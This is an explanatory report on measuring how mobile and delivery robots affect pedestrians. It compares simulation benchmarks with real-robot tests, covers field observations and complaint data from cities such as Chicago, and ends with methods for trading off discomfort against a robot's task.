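Path measures such as minimum distance and time within 0.4 metres are suitable for screening. For example, a team that has changed its planner can use them to find the simulated runs that became much worse. A small difference in one measure isn't enough to decide which of two planners people would prefer, because a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation in ratings unexplained.

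A combined predictor such as Jafari and colleagues' can help a team decide which encounters to follow up. In their data, checking the 63 passes it marked as uncomfortable would have found 32 of the 50 uncomfortable ones, compared with about 22 from checking 63 passes at random.

SN26 is better suited to comparing the overall quality of runs, provided they resemble its training data, in which a robot goes to a goal in a room 6 to 10 metres across at no more than 2 metres per second. A hospital with long corridors should first collect ratings from its own staff and patients and check whether SN26 ranks the runs in a similar order. A language model needs the same check, and should also beat the trivial guess before anyone relies on it.

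Using a score to change what the robot does is riskier. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns that people rate a robot as more competent when they are standing close to it. People may come closer because the robot is already doing well. If so, a planner that moved the robot closer to people to raise its score could make things worse.

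Diehl and colleagues instead specified which variables they thought influenced the ratings, and used the resulting model to choose better movements for a robot that was doing badly. They then showed the new movements to people online, who rated the robot's competence 83 per cent higher. Any team that tunes a planner to a score needs new ratings of the new behaviour, because the old correlation with ratings no longer shows that the score works.

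No score described here has been compared with people's reports of fear, so none has passed even the first test as a measure of fear. A team that needs to know whether its robot frightens people has to ask those who met it. If the team keeps the recorded paths with the answers, it can also test whether any formula predicts those answers.

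## Reading a benchmark result

Most people choosing a navigation method will read these scores in a table comparing several methods on the same benchmark. The scores depend on how the robot drove, but also on who or what played the pedestrians, how those pedestrians reacted, and which runs the researchers counted.

### From scenario to score

For Francis and colleagues, a benchmark has at least three parts: a system that can run both the navigation software and the pedestrians, well-defined scenarios, and measures. Arena, a simulator now in its fifth version, shows how these parts produce a score. Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Arena 5.0*, describe a test with these steps:

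1. Software generates 12 virtual buildings: hospitals, offices and warehouses, each at four levels of difficulty.
2. It adds simulated pedestrians and gives the robot a starting point and a goal.
3. Each navigation method drives the robot 15 times in every building, or 180 times in all.
4. An evaluation program calculates about two dozen measures from the recorded runs.
5. The program averages each measure and plots the results.

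Someone who sees only the final plot can't tell how success was defined or what was measured. For example, Arena counts a run as a success if there were fewer than two collisions, so a robot can hit somebody once and still succeed. The five measures under the heading "human discomfort" are all distances, times, speeds or directions of movement, and none uses people's own reports of discomfort.

An overall ranking would hide even more. *Benchmark Results*, from the earlier benchmark SEANavBench, gives no single-number ranking and reports safety, efficiency and "socialness" separately.

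### Four simulators and a real robot

Benchmarks differ most in where their pedestrians come from. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replays recordings of real crowds. *SEAN 2.0* (Tsoi, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) moves its pedestrians with the social force model, as does *HuNavSim*, whose pedestrians Arena now uses. *RESONATE* (November 2026) reports tests with a real robot and real people.

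| Benchmark | Situations | Pedestrians | Main measures of the effect on people | Does anyone rate the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocNavBench | 33 crowded episodes of up to a minute | Recordings of real people, who never react | Distance to the nearest person, time to collision | No |
| SEAN 2.0 | Crossing, moving along the same line, joining a group, leaving a group, nobody nearby | Social force model | Number of approaches within 0.45 m | No, but seven roboticists commented on the software |
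| HuNavSim | Passing, crossing and a mixed scene | Social force model, with six reactions to the robot | Distances, time in Hall's zones, social work | No |
| Arena 5.0 | Generated hospitals, offices and warehouses | HuNavSim's pedestrians | Distances, time and speed in intimate space, time facing people | No, but 20 people assessed the software |
| RESONATE | Eight staged encounters | 30 volunteers | Distances, time in Hall's zones, social work | Yes |

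Biswas and colleagues left out human ratings because they wanted a tool that scores automatically. Their recordings show people walking without a robot, and they assume that a considerate robot would let those people keep to the same paths. They think this assumption suits dense crowds but not a supermarket aisle, where both sides would normally make a little room.

A test named after a situation may not produce that situation. Tsoi and colleagues divided an hour of driving equally among five situations they had set up by hand. Nobody was within 2.4 metres of the robot in 82 per cent of the resulting examples, and less than 1 per cent were crossings. A good average from a test like this may mostly reflect how the robot drives when nobody is near it.

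The crowd also changes the score. When Tsoi and colleagues tested the same four navigation programs among different simulated crowds, the average number of approaches within 0.45 metres ranged from 1.0 to 2.5. SEAN 2.0 results from two papers are therefore comparable only if the crowd was the same.

### What happened in 320 real runs

RESONATE, which shares some researchers with *Metrics vs Surveys*, tested eight navigation methods on a small wheeled robot that moved at up to 0.6 metres per second. Six of the methods were versions of two general-purpose planners. The dynamic window approach (DWA) tries many combinations of speed and turn and picks the one with the best score. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) simulates many short paths and steers towards the better ones. Each planner had a plain version that treated people as obstacles, a version with a penalty zone around each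 person, and a version with a penalty based on social work. The other two methods, the social force model and ORCA (a geometric rule for avoiding collisions), are models of crowd movement that drove the robot directly.

Each method faced eight situations, five times each, in an area of 4 by 5 metres:

- passing someone in a corridor
- overtaking someone in a corridor
- three arrangements of people crossing
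- a narrow turn with someone coming the other way
- a room with one person standing and two walking
- a "curious person" who kept blocking the robot from about half a metre away

Ten cameras tracked everyone to within millimetres. The 30 volunteers were Italians aged 20 to 40, about three quarters of them men, and most were somewhat familiar with robots. They took part in an average of about 20 runs each. They rated the robot from 1 to 5 for safety, friendliness, naturalness and how well it anticipated people's movements, without knowing which method was controlling it.

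The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 of the 320 runs. It ran out of time in 24, hit an object in 8, hit a person in 7, and failed in 3 because of software faults. DWA with the extra zone succeeded in all 40 of its runs. The researchers judged MPPI with social work to be the best compromise overall, and it had the highest average rating in four of the eight situations.

The ratings support that ranking only weakly. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant difference in ratings was in naturalness at the narrow turn. No method was significantly better than another for perceived safety or friendliness in any situation. With five runs per combination, the test could easily have missed differences that matter to people.

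At the narrow turn, distance and ratings disagreed:

| Method | Runs completed | Average minimum distance | Naturalness | Average of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| DWA, extra zone | 5 of 5 | 0.50 m | 2.40 | 3.05 |
| DWA, social work | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 1.00 | 2.38 |
| MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 3.90 | 3.85 |
| MPPI, extra zone | 3 of 5 | 0.47 m | 3.30 | 3.33 |
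| MPPI, social work | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| ORCA | 1 of 5 | 0.60 m | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| Social force model | 4 of 5 | 0.45 m | 3.50 | 3.45 |

DWA with social work had the lowest average rating, although it kept the greatest distance and would have ranked first on a benchmark that measured only distance. In the four failed runs, it had stopped partway round the corner just as the other person appeared.

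The researchers also report a strong correlation between distance and perceived safety in two situations. The published averages for passing give a correlation of 0.67, but there are only eight of them, one per method, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.93.

### What simulated people hide

A simulated crowd can make a robot look better or worse than it is. ORCA guarantees that nobody collides as long as everyone follows its rule, so a robot among ORCA pedestrians benefits from their help in avoiding collisions. In SocNavBench, the recorded pedestrians don't follow that rule, and a robot using ORCA hit people in 8 of the 33 episodes, even though Biswas and colleagues had adjusted it to do all the avoiding. That result probably makes the robot look worse than it is, since real people would have stepped aside to prevent some of those collisions.

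Pedestrians in a social force simulation aren't startled when a robot appears behind them or annoyed when they have to give way, and they give way the hundredth time exactly as they did the first. A navigation method that relies on people's patience can therefore score well in these simulations.

HuNavSim's developers tried to make simulated people more varied. A "regular" character treats the robot as another pedestrian and an "impassive" one treats it as an obstacle. A "surprised" character stops and looks at it. A "curious" one walks up to it for about 30 seconds, a "scared" one keeps well away, and a "threatening" one tries to block its path for about 40 seconds. In one test, three planners each drove through a scene containing a regular, a curious and a threatening character. The robot spent these shares of its time within 1.2 metres of each:

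| Planner | Regular | Curious | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social rules | 4% | 10% | 67% |
| Extra cost around people | 5% | 12% | 67% |
| Social forces | 2% | 14% | 63% |

The planner based on social forces had the lowest share with the regular character and the highest with the curious one. The minimum distance was 0.15 to 0.21 metres with the threatening character, compared with about a metre with the regular one. Part of the difference may come from where each character started, but the threatening character was clearly responsible for most of the time the robot spent near it. Researchers who average over all three characters would attribute that time to the robot.

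These characters are only a partial remedy, because a programmer decided in advance how each would react. The test also left out the surprised and scared characters. Including a scared one could even improve the robot's score, since a character who flees gets farther from the robot.

*HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025) adds random variation to how simulated people walk and lets users build longer sequences of behaviour. In the paper's example, a warehouse worker notices the robot, walks over to look at it and then goes back to work. The paper also adds four "danger and surprise" measures. Like the "fear" and "panic" costs described earlier, these are calculated from movement.

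Using real people doesn't remove the problem entirely. In seven of RESONATE's eight situations, the volunteers treated the robot as another person and changed course only to avoid a possible collision, much like HuNavSim's regular character. In the eighth, the researchers dropped the safety rating because the volunteer was deliberately getting close, though someone who walks up to a robot out of curiosity can be frightened when it moves.

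RESONATE was also meant to include methods that learn in simulation, but most of those the researchers tried worked poorly on the real robot. One popular method could update its movements only once every two seconds on the robot's computer, compared with 20 times a second for the methods RESONATE included. A high score in simulation therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work in a real corridor.

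### The runs that disappear

*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, August 2026) tested a new way of training robots to keep their distance from people. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward falls when the robot moves further into the space around simulated people and rises when it moves out again.

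The benchmark's social measures cover only runs in which the robot reached its goal, in order to separate comfort from the ability to do the task. Collisions and timeouts already show up in the success rate, and failed runs often end early, which distorts measures such as minimum distance and the intrusion ratio.

That reasoning is sound, but the rule can make a robot look more considerate when it has merely failed in the difficult runs. Suppose a robot completes 50 runs in a quiet building, with an intrusion ratio of 5 per cent in each, and 50 in a crowded one, with 25 per cent in each. Its average is 15 per cent. Another robot behaves identically but gives up in 40 of the crowded runs. Only 60 runs now count:

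average = (50 × 5% + 10 × 25%) ÷ 60 = 8.3%

The intrusion ratio has almost halved, although the robot is no more considerate.

Something similar may have affected the comparison by Soualhi and colleagues. These are the results for one of their learning methods in a simulated corridor:

| Reward for social behaviour | Successful runs | Runs ending in collision | Time within 0.45 m, successful runs only |
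|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 27% | 10.9% |
| Based on distance | 67% | 31% | 7.9% |
| Based on approach speed | 59% | 37% | 6.6% |
| New reward | 74% | 23% | 5.5% |

With the reward based on approach speed, the robot collided more often than with no social reward, and those collisions took some of its closest encounters out of the calculation. Its much better result in the last column may partly reflect those missing encounters. The new reward had both the highest success rate and the least intrusion, so its advantage is unlikely to come from losing difficult runs. Soualhi and colleagues noticed the same effect when they restricted what the robot could see. It sometimes kept more distance but succeeded less often, and they suggest that the encounters that counted were easier.

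One solution is to compare methods only on runs that all of them completed. Biswas and colleagues did this for most measures, using 29 of their 33 episodes. In the invented example, both robots would score 8.3 per cent on the 60 runs they both completed. This correctly shows no difference in behaviour, but it leaves out the 40 runs that one of them couldn't finish.

Including failed runs causes a different problem, as in RESONATE, where a robot that got stuck at the narrow turn came out best on distance because the social measures counted failed runs. It is safer to publish the intrusion ratio and the success rate for each situation and to report failed runs separately. In the example, the table would show intrusion ratios of 5 per cent in quiet runs and 25 per cent in crowded ones for both robots, with success rates in the crowd of 100 per cent for one robot and 20 per cent for the other.

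### Which harms the benchmarks cover

In this table, "measured" means that at least one of the five benchmarks records the thing directly. "Approximated" means that it records something related.

| Harm | Coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fright from behind | Approximated | RESONATE includes overtaking and a safety rating, and HuNavSim 2.0 calculates "surprise", but none records whether anyone was startled |
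| Close passing | Measured | All five record distances or close approaches |
| Blocked paths | Approximated | HuNavSim records pedestrians' average speed, and SocNavBench uses time to collision, but neither times how long a person had to wait |
| Being watched | Approximated | Arena records how long the robot faces people, but not what its cameras capture or keep |
| Repeated exposure | Absent | Simulated people have no memory of earlier runs, and RESONATE doesn't analyse how ratings changed over a volunteer's many runs |
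| Effects on children | Absent | Arena can place children in a scene but has no separate measure for them, and RESONATE's volunteers were all adults |
| Effects on disabled people | Absent | Biswas and colleagues mention that detours are costly for wheelchair users, but their scores treat all pedestrians alike |

Average pedestrian speed can be a misleading measure of how much a robot holds people up. In HuNavSim's passing test, pedestrians averaged 0.47 metres per second with the planner that had no social rules and 0.34 with the one based on social forces. The runs lasted 25.5 and 35.7 seconds respectively, and speed multiplied by time is about 12 metres in both. The pedestrians probably walked the same distance and then stood at their goals while the slower robot finished.

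Another team could use RESONATE's published recordings to fill one of these gaps. The recordings contain the tracked positions of real people, so the team could calculate how long each person slowed down or stopped, without staging new encounters.

### Questions for a "socially compliant" robot

Researchers often make broad claims from narrow tests. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that proposed navigation methods. Only 16 surveyed people who had met the robot, and only 6 of those also tested a competing method. Of the 26 papers that claimed to outperform other methods, 22 used at most two measures or compared against at most two other methods.

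Anyone who reads that a method is "socially compliant" can ask:

- Were the pedestrians real, recorded or simulated, and could they get out of the robot's way?
- If people rated the robot, who were they, what instructions did they have, and did they meet it or watch it?
- Which harm does each measure represent, and has anyone compared that measure with people's reports?
- For how much of the test was anyone near the robot?
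- What counted as a success, and did failed runs count towards the social measures?
- What were the success rate and the worst encounter in each situation?
- Did the researchers tune the rival methods as carefully as their own?
- Is the difference larger than chance would produce, given how many comparisons they made?

In a small laboratory, 30 adults aged 20 to 40 tended to give high ratings to RESONATE's preferred method, MPPI with social work, but its safety ratings were not significantly better than those of any other method. A hospital could use this result to decide which method to try first in its own corridors.

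## Measuring harm to passers-by in streets and public buildings

Unlike RESONATE's volunteers, people who meet a delivery robot on their way to work haven't agreed to meet a robot or to answer questions about it. They may be in too much of a hurry to stop for an interviewer. Anyone who was badly frightened may take a different street afterwards, so the interviewer never meets them. To measure harm to bystanders, researchers have to record what people do without relying on their cooperation, and also look for people who now avoid the places where they met the robot.

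### Watching people make way

In the summer of 2022, researchers from Delft University of Technology drove a robot around a former navy base in Amsterdam with both narrow pavements and open areas. *Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025) describes 427 encounters in which the robot and a person would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction. The robot weighed 50 kilograms and was about a metre long. A partly hidden operator drove it at 1 metre per second, steering around parked bicycles but not around people, and braked only if someone was less than 50 centimetres ahead. People therefore had to resolve nearly every conflict themselves.

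An observer filled in a form for each encounter, which avoided filming people without their consent. The observer recorded the angle at which the paths met, whether, when and how the person yielded, what emotion they showed, how close they came to the robot and how often they looked at it.

People yielded in all but 13 encounters (3 per cent), usually well before a collision was likely. In 5 of the 14 encounters with people who were standing still, the person did not yield. Someone waiting at a door or reading a sign may not see why they should move, or may not have noticed the robot.

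Both observers coded the same 20 encounters as a check on the forms:

| What they recorded | Encounters on which they agreed |
|---|---|
| Angle at which the paths met | 20 of 20 |
| Whether the person yielded | 20 of 20 |
| Whether the person changed direction | 19 of 20 |
| Whether the person changed speed | 14 of 20 |
| The person's apparent emotion | 9 of 20 |

Almost everybody yields, so the perfect agreement on yielding is less impressive than it looks. Still, the table suggests that observers can count intrusions on people's paths fairly reliably but can't tell how people feel about them.

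The study also does not cover encounters like the Macau incident, in which a robot came up behind a person. In its "from behind" encounters, pedestrians and cyclists overtook the slow robot.

Pedestrians seemed to react less often in West Hollywood, California, where the company Serve Robotics runs delivery robots. Marohn (2025), in *Navigating Shared Space*, coded 25 encounters in a pilot study:

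- Eleven people swerved: five by less than a metre, four by 1 to 3 metres and two by more than 3 metres.
- Five stopped or slowed down.
- Nine made no significant change.

In the pilot, 64 per cent reacted, but with 25 encounters the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 80 per cent. The figure isn't comparable with Amsterdam's 97 per cent, because Zhou counted only encounters that were heading for a collision. The pilot's totals also depend on definitions. Marohn reports that 64 per cent of people had "neutral" reactions and continued without significant adjustments, which conflicts with the 36 per cent counted as making no significant change. Researchers need to define an encounter and a reaction before they start counting, and to observe the same pavement without robots for comparison.

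Traffic engineers code near misses more strictly using post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a cyclist crosses a point on a path 1.5 seconds after a robot clears it, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues applied this measure to five days of video from ten sites at Northern Arizona University, where about 30 delivery robots shared paths with students. Moderate and dangerous conflicts clustered near narrow and intersecting paths. They tended to be more severe when the robot crossed a person's path, and the person was often the one who swerved or stopped to avoid a collision.

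Like path irregularity, post-encroachment time can fail to show that a person stopped for the robot. If a woman stops suddenly and waits ten seconds for the robot to clear the path, she will reach the crossing point long after it has left, and the encounter will look safe.

Observers can change how people react to a robot. A pedestrian who sees somebody with a clipboard following a robot may assume that the robot is under control. *Robots Among Us* (2022) reports that students who watched delivery robots in San José for 12 hours walked at a distance to avoid this kind of influence.

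### Asking people on the spot

An intercept interview, in which a researcher stops people just after they pass the robot, can reveal feelings that observers can't see. In Amsterdam, researchers held 32 of these interviews with 60 people. Most answers were positive when they asked how people had experienced the robot, with words such as "strange", "interesting" and "nice", and people mentioned discomfort in only five interviews. People were more critical when asked whether the robot should adapt its behaviour, so asking only the first question would have missed most of the criticism. The researchers classed 11 interviews as clearly in favour of a change, 7 as not wanting one, and 14 as somewhere in between.

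These interviews covered only about 7.5 per cent of encounters. The researchers picked people partly to get a range of ages and reactions, and some people refused. People walking together answered together, so a nervous person may have kept quiet in front of friends. The results therefore can't show what share of all passers-by felt uncomfortable.

Missing people who have already changed their habits is a bigger problem. Gehrke and colleagues showed people at the university videos of a pedestrian or cyclist having to dodge an oncoming robot. Respondents who had previously changed their own paths because of robots were less comfortable with having to dodge. If some of them now avoid the robots' usual routes, interviews on those routes will make people seem more comfortable than they are.

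### People who can't step aside

A wheelchair user who meets a robot on a narrow pavement may have to reverse to the last dropped kerb. In the Amsterdam study she would count as having yielded, just like someone who took half a step to the side, so the total wouldn't show how much more trouble the robot had caused her.

Robots and wheelchair users also need the same parts of the street. For *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), researchers interviewed people with mobility disabilities and people who build robots, then brought both groups together in workshops. The researchers point out that delivery robots have similar difficulties on pavements to people with mobility disabilities, and can become obstacles themselves. A robot that needs a ramp to cross the road may well wait on it. The University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship's delivery robots after a student who uses a wheelchair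 tweeted that one had partially blocked a kerb ramp, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). A path measure would probably have scored that robot well, since it was hardly moving.

A blind pedestrian who hasn't detected a quiet robot won't swerve or slow down, so an observer would write "no reaction" just before she walks into it. Connecticut Public (2026) reports that the robots carry a flag at about eye level so that drivers can see them, and that a man in Chicago stumbled into one and needed stitches around his eye. The flag is a clear hazard for somebody whose cane finds only the wheels, since even a sighted man can walk into it. The same report mentions robots running over people's feet and gives the weight of an empty Serve robot as 220 pounds (100 kilograms), so anyone who can't jump aside has good reason to feel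 unsafe.

A general count will include too few disabled people to measure how robots affect them. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a study of 427 encounters would include about two wheelchair users. It is better to recruit wheelchair users, blind people and people who use walking frames separately, pay them, and go with them along the robots' normal routes. Researchers can then record how long each person had to wait, whether they had to turn back or enter the road, and whether they would use the route again.

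Measurements should also cover parents with pushchairs and people walking dogs. Zhou's observers saw only seven encounters with pushchairs, but the people pushing them left the robot less room than others did and seemed to the observers to expect it to yield. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023) summarises a study in Utrecht in which some people fled from a robot, in some cases because they were trying to control their dogs.

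### Being recorded

A robot that keeps its distance from pedestrians can still intrude on them by filming them. Coco Robotics' delivery robots in Chicago each have five cameras that record constantly, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The company describes its video collection as "massive and growing" and uses it to develop self-driving software. Video can also serve purposes unrelated to deliveries. In *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025), researchers used the sensors on delivery robots to record how pedestrians move and use pavements, and proposed continuous monitoring as a way to improve streets. Such monitoring may well be useful to planners, but it records people who are only walking past the robots.

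Two separate measurements are necessary. The first is what the robots capture: how many recognisable people they film, how long the operator keeps the video, who can watch it and what else the operator uses it for. This information can come only from the operator's records. If 100 robots each passed 500 people a day, the fleet would make 50,000 recordings of passers-by daily, though many would be of the same people.

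The second is whether people feel watched, which researchers have to ask about. The two do not always match. A woman may film the robot on her phone without wondering whether it is filming her, while a man may cross the road to avoid a camera that was switched off. *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), the No Sidewalk Bots campaign's own page, reports that some people have used its petition's incident form to express concern about surveillance. These reports do not show how common the concern is.

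### When robots fill the pavement

On 31 August 2026, a woman out for a run in Chicago filmed a group of Coco delivery robots clogging the pavement. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) describes residents' frustration about blocked pavements. Coco said that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station. The company apologised, saying that the robots were moving normally again within minutes and that it had added safeguards, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026).

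Scores for each robot's path could easily miss the harm that several robots cause by blocking a pavement together. A robot standing in a queue isn't moving or on a collision course with anyone. But suppose the pavement is 2.4 metres wide and each robot takes up 0.6 metres. One robot leaves 1.8 metres, which is enough for a wheelchair, while three side by side leave 0.6 metres, which is too narrow for most. Because the harm comes from the robots' combined position, the measure should be how many minutes a day the pavement's clear width falls below a set limit, such as 1.2 metres.

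Delivery robots can block a pavement even when their software is working correctly. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, a man in Lincoln Park said that several robots sometimes wait outside one restaurant and take up much of the pavement. Two companies operate in the city, and neither will see the full queue if it looks only at its own robots, so the city would have to combine their location data.

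A fleet can also make rare events frequent, even if no robot behaves any worse. Suppose a robot frightens a particular resident once in every 1,000 passes. She would be frightened about once every three years if one robot passed her each day, but about seven times a year if 20 did.

### What gets into the records

Chicago licensed the delivery-robot company Coco in November 2024, and Serve joined the pilot programme in September 2025. About 100 robots were operating in the city in 2026, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts. One of the city's stated aims was to find out whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The companies' permits require them to report injuries, and two city departments review monthly reports from both companies,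 according to WBEZ (2026). However, injury reports can't show how many people the robots inconvenienced.

Incident totals differ widely between sources. In 2025 the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles, according to the Chicago Tribune story in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. By 8 December 2025, more than 350 people had submitted incident reports through the petition, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By February 2026 the campaign's count had passed 900.

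Neither total measures how often the robots harmed people. Companies decide what to report, and some of their Chicago reports describe damage to robots. One robot ended up in a canal, and people flipped three others. Records from a 2021 pilot in Pittsburgh also mix harm to robots with harm to people. They list 17 incidents over about 1,400 trips, nearly all of which were simulated deliveries. In at least 13 incidents, people had kicked, flipped, vandalised or otherwise interfered with a robot, and in one a robot hit a seated café customer. Residents reported some of the incidents through emergency and city phone lines. *Sharing the Sidewalk*, a study based on observing the same pilot, also describes robots distracting people and getting in their way, which people are less likely to report by phone.

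Companies and injured people may also disagree about what happened. A 33-year-old man told the Tribune he had tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had walked away without visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him. If nobody had pursued the matter, a record based on the robot's video might have shown no injury.

The petition has the opposite bias. Its page asks people to support a pause, so it attracts those who already dislike the robots. Several people can report the same event, and news coverage brings in more reports whether or not the robots have changed. The reports are still useful for learning what can go wrong. By late November 2025, the most common theme was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. Those affected included people who use wheelchairs, walking frames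 and crutches.

In December 2025 Chicago added a category for robots to 311, its phone and online service for non-emergency requests. Only residents who know about the category and expect a response are likely to use it. The city inspector general's *OIG Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) concluded that the information on 311's public platforms contributes to confusion and distrust. It also found that the unit that could have analysed complaints in more depth is limited to a support role. A fall in robot complaints could therefore mean that the robots had improved or that residents had given up reporting problems.

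Resident surveys reach people who haven't complained, but usually only those who choose to answer. In a poll by one Chicago alderman, 83 per cent of respondents strongly disagreed with allowing the robots, 404 Media reports. This measures the strength of respondents' views well but is a poor guide to how often robots bother people, because someone can oppose robots without having met one. A man whose security camera filmed a robot smashing a bus shelter told the Tribune that the robots "don't really bother me", and people like him have little reason to answer a survey.

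Complaint totals also depend on where the robots operate. Most of the early complaints came from the North Side, where many of the robots worked. According to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026), Serve expanded in December 2026 to three South Side areas with more than 48,000 residents. Complaints from these areas will probably rise from almost nothing, even if the robots behave as they do elsewhere.

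### What zero complaints can prove

A company might argue that its robots have passed people 10,000 times without a single report of a fright. If the true rate of reported frights were p per pass, the chance of getting none in 10,000 passes would be

(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of reported frights is below about 0.03 per cent, or 3 in 10,000. When no frights are reported, dividing 3 by the number of passes gives approximately the same limit. This assumes that the passes are independent and resemble those the company wants to draw conclusions about.

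But people don't report every fright. If they report one in 100, the limit on the true rate is 100 times higher:

0.03% ÷ 0.01 = 3%

If only one in a hundred frightened people reports it, the robots could have frightened 300 people in those 10,000 passes and there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no reports. If one in ten reports it, the same chance corresponds to about 30 people, or 0.3 per cent of passes. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the reporting rate, which can't be estimated from the company's records.

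Asking people directly is much more informative than waiting for them to report frights. If researchers choose 100 passes at random, ask everyone involved and find no frights, the upper limit on the fright rate is 3 ÷ 100, or 3 per cent. If people report only one fright in 100, it would take 10,000 passes without a report to reach the same limit. With 300 answers, the limit falls to 1 per cent. Refusals weaken this result because frightened people may be more likely to walk away, so researchers should also publish the result assuming that some of those who refused were frightened.

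Chicago's figure of a handful of incidents in nearly 30,000 miles can't be used in the formula, which needs the number of passes, not miles. In Amsterdam, researchers saw a conflict about every four minutes at 1 metre per second, or six or seven per mile. At that rate, 30,000 miles would involve roughly 200,000 conflicts. Chicago's streets and robots are different, so the true number could be far from this, but it would be large enough that thousands of frights could have gone unreported.

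### A monitoring plan

A city or building manager who wants to know how robots affect passers-by could do the following:

1. **Count encounters.** Operators log every time a robot comes within 3 metres of a person, and independent observers check a sample of the logs. The city combines data from all companies and also records how long robots leave too little room to pass.
2. **Sample at random.** Researchers draw times and places in advance, including nights, bad weather and crowded corners. They approach every fifth person who passes a robot, for instance, and record refusals. They recruit disabled people separately and report their results separately.
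3. **Record severity.** For intrusions, the levels could be a small adjustment, a stop or detour, and being unable to pass. For fear, they could be a brief start, a fright that lasted, and one that needed medical help or changed where the person goes. The city publishes the number at each level for every 10,000 encounters, not an average. It treats complaints and incident reports as cases to investigate, not as the rate.
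4. **Include people who stay away.** Before the robots arrive and again six months later, researchers contact a random sample of addresses and ask whether anyone has changed their route, stopped going out alone or avoided a place because of robots. They ask the same questions in a similar area without robots. If 2 per cent of people in an area of 48,000 had changed their route, that would be 960 people, and an interviewer standing beside the robots would meet very few of them.

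## Weighing discomfort against the robot's task

A hospital or city that has measured how its robots affect people still has to decide how much discomfort to accept. Keeping a robot on its charger would avoid frightening anyone, but the robot would make no deliveries. Planning software always includes some tradeoff between discomfort and the task, even if nobody has discussed what it should be.

### Four ways to choose a route

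Suppose a supply robot can cross a hospital by five routes. A team has measured how long each one takes and how many seconds the robot spends within half a metre of someone ("crowding" for short). The figures are invented:

| Route | Time | Crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across the waiting area | 60 s | 20 s |
| Along the waiting area's wall | 90 s | 14 s |
| Side corridor | 120 s | 2 s |
| Side corridor, past the lifts | 130 s | 6 s |
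| Round the outside of the building | 300 s | 0 s |

The most common method is a weighted sum:

cost = time + w × crowding

The weight w is how many seconds of delay the team would accept to avoid one second of crowding. The robot takes the route with the lowest weighted total. If w is 1, the total is 80 for the route straight across and 122 for the side corridor, so the robot drives through the waiting area. If w is 10, the totals are 260 and 140, so it takes the side corridor. The robot switches to the side corridor when w passes about 3.3, and to the route round the outside when w passes 90.

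A weighted sum assumes that enough saved time can make up for any amount of crowding. It can also miss good options. The route along the wall is the least crowded way to deliver within 100 seconds, but no value of w selects it, because whenever it scores better than the route straight across, the side corridor scores better still. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* that weighted sums miss such options whenever the trade-off curve is not convex, meaning that some good compromises lie on the worse side of a straight line between their neighbours.

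The team could instead set a limit, such as no more than 15 seconds of crowding, and choose the fastest route that meets it, which here is the wall route. Someone must be able to justify the number, and under this rule 14 seconds of crowding counts as no worse than none. If every route exceeds the limit, the robot has no acceptable plan and may stop.

Limits also need to be separate from the reward when a robot is trained. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) notes that an ordinary reward adds everything into one total, so nothing keeps the safety part within a chosen range. Its robot learns from a separate intrusion cost with a preset limit. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026), on robots that follow a person through a crowd, gives each kind of cost its own threshold, so a designer can tighten one directly. It matters whether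 such a limit applies to every run or only to the average, because an acceptable average can still include some very bad runs.

Under a strict priority order, the robot does as well as possible on the most important aim and considers the next one only to break ties. It spends five minutes going round the building to avoid two seconds of crowding if avoiding crowding comes first, and always drives straight across if time does. Razzaq and colleagues note that when quantities such as time and crowding can take any value, exact ties almost never occur, so the lower priorities rarely affect the route. They also prove that no single score can reproduce a strict priority order over such quantities.

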